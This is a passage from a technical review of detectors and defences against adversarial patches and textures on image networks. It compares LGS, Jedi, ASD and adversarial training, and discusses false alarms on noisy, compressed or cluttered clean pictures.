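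|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21 | 36.99 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 5.94 |
| LGS | 95.93 | 24.76 | 3.91 | 4.25 | 0.44 | 98.83 |
| Jedi | 92.67 | 64.40 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 80.36 | 92.85 |
| ASD | 96.34 | 58.78 | 15.86 | 4.71 | 85.94 | 18.95 |
| Adversarial training | 95.96 | 55.46 | 29.08 | 39.59 | 99.01 | 100.00 |
| ASD with adversarial training | 96.12 | 88.00 | 70.08 | 54.64 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

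Against an attacker who knew the defence, the image gradient and entropy gave little protection from textures, and ASD alone did little better. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures so that it resists faint noise, helped more than any of the three. Adding LGS to adversarial training raised average precision on AdvTexture from 29.08 to 44.63, whereas adding Jedi lowered it slightly to 28.59.

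The filmed results are harder to interpret. LGS almost completely restored detection for the camouflage but didn't improve it at all for AdvTexture, while Jedi worked well on both. A defence based on JPEG compression reached only 18.81 on the camouflage, so the camouflage wasn't so fragile that any disturbance would break it. Each column covers 192 frames from six videos of a single attack, so one design could account for much of the difference. The researchers also had to write their own version of LGS.

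Textures probably evade these defences because they cover so much of the person. A small patch relies on strong contrast to outweigh everything else in the image. A texture can achieve the same effect with a weaker pattern over a larger area, so no part of it stands out. The same paper shows that even a patch can work without strong contrast. When the attacker kept the patch's pixel values within a range of 0.17, the patch had weaker detail than the clean crops, yet it reduced average precision with ASD from 96.34 to 58.78. Similarly, in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020), patches optimised to evade a detector that used fine detail needed more distortion but had smoother textures and colour gradients.

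All the texture results are for networks that detect people. The paper's one test on an image classifier used Brown patches, so we don't know how LGS or Jedi would handle a texture wrapped around a classified object.

### Sharp and dense patterns in clean pictures

Sensor noise can make a picture of an ordinary subject look suspicious. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels out of 255, as in a grainy night photograph, gives even a blank wall an average image gradient of about 17 levels. If the sharpest edge in the picture is a jump of 170 levels or less, much of the wall reaches the LGS threshold of 0.1, and LGS with $\lambda = 2.3$ dims those parts by about a quarter. The same noise raises the wall's entropy from almost zero to more than 5 bits, not far below the threshold of 5.7 in the earlier Jedi example.

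Compression removes fine detail, which reduces the gradients LGS measures, but heavy JPEG compression also leaves faint edges every eight pixels. In a hazy picture without strong edges, LGS could treat these as sharp.

Clean images of small print, wire fences or leaves can have several edges in one LGS window, and two strong edges are enough to flag it. These images could also produce dense clusters in a guided backpropagation map, which partly reproduces the image's edges regardless of the label. A printed logo on a plain shirt is a compact block of strong detail, much like the patches SpaNN trains on. If the logo identifies the object, it may also fail the transfer tests in SentiNet and Jujutsu.

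Results on ordinary test photographs provide only limited evidence of how common such errors are. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that Jujutsu raised false alarms more often on pictures of objects than on pictures of faces or scenery.

### Patches in noisy pictures

Noise can also strengthen an attack. *The Unseen Adversaries* combines ten printable patches with three kinds of noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the random variation in how much light reaches each pixel) and impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark. ResNet-50 labelled 82.70% of clean pictures and 60.85% of patched ones correctly. Adding noise to the patched pictures reduced accuracy to between 12.49% and 19.65%.

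Noise alone would have caused some of that loss, but the comparison doesn't include noise without a patch. The attack success rate, which is more informative, rose from 7.04% without noise to about 28% to 30% with it. This rate presumably counts only pictures given the label the attacker wanted, since 7.04% is far below the network's error rate on patched pictures. Noise alone would rarely produce that label. A vision transformer was much less affected, with a success rate of 0.71% without noise and at most 5.70% with it.

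This is a problem for detectors that compare a patch with its surroundings. Noise makes the background sharper, so the patch stands out less in the image gradient just when it has more effect on the label.

The same paper tests trained detectors that pass features from a standard network to a simple classifier, without using gradients or saliency maps. The best combination was 99.00% accurate on ImageNet pictures when the patches were in the training data, but the best accuracy for unfamiliar patches was 76.90%. Noise absent from training had a smaller effect. It lowered one detector's accuracy on familiar patches from 97.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on unfamiliar ones fell by about five or six points.

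None of these figures is a false alarm rate. With equal numbers of clean and patched pictures, a detector that is 94.9% accurate could be wrongly flagging anywhere from none to about one in ten of the noisy clean pictures.

### How often do detectors flag corrupted clean pictures?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on noisy pictures have the same underlying cause. They recommended that researchers also test defences on collections such as ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur, weather effects and compression. Few designers of patch detectors have followed this advice. Nobody appears to have published a false alarm rate for a gradient- or saliency-based patch detector on corrupted but unattacked pictures, or on clean pictures chosen for their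 dense text or foliage.

The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of detector. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, argue that many detectors are likely to mistake random noise for an attack because they only check whether a picture resembles clean ones. They instead use a network to reconstruct the picture, assuming the classifier's label is correct. Random noise usually leaves the label unchanged, so the reconstruction should still be close to the picture. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the reconstruction will look more like a dog and match the picture poorly. This should reduce false alarms on noisy pictures, but an ordinary misclassified picture could still trigger one, as with AdvCheck.

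*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives one of the few usable measurements, for a detector that apparently uses neither gradients nor saliency maps. On small pictures with Gaussian noise, the detector had an accuracy of 96.43%, a precision of 0.97 and a detection rate of 0.96. If half the test pictures were attacked, these numbers imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. The paper concludes that natural corruptions don't trigger the detector, but results for Gaussian noise can't establish that fog, motion blur or compression don't trigger it.

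*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a defence that adds a small object to the picture and raises an alarm if the network fails to recognise it. The paper reports a false alarm on one untampered photograph, where the network missed the object because of the complex background.

As with AdvCheck, whether an alarm on a corrupted picture is an error depends on the detector's purpose. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights to find anything unlike the training data, and counts both corrupted and attacked pictures as anomalies. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020), a score designed for attacks also distinguished corruptions that made the network misclassify a picture from those that didn't affect its prediction. The paper presents this as a way to monitor a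 network's reliability.

*USAD* (2026) tests whether a batch of pictures comes from the same source as a clean reference set, with a mathematical guarantee that can hold the false alarm rate to a chosen level. The guarantee applies only if clean pictures in use resemble the reference set, and a new camera or a change of season can break that condition without any attack. The paper acknowledges that the method may flag harmless changes, although in its test of one such change, the results were easy to distinguish from those for attacked batches.

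An overall false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate on some cameras or scenes. Suppose 2% of a camera network's pictures show dense foliage, and a detector flags half of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false alarm rate is about 1.5%, which may look tolerable, but it would flag half the pictures from a camera that faces a hedge all day. A defender therefore needs a separate false alarm rate for each camera and each common kind of scene, including scenes at night and in the rain.
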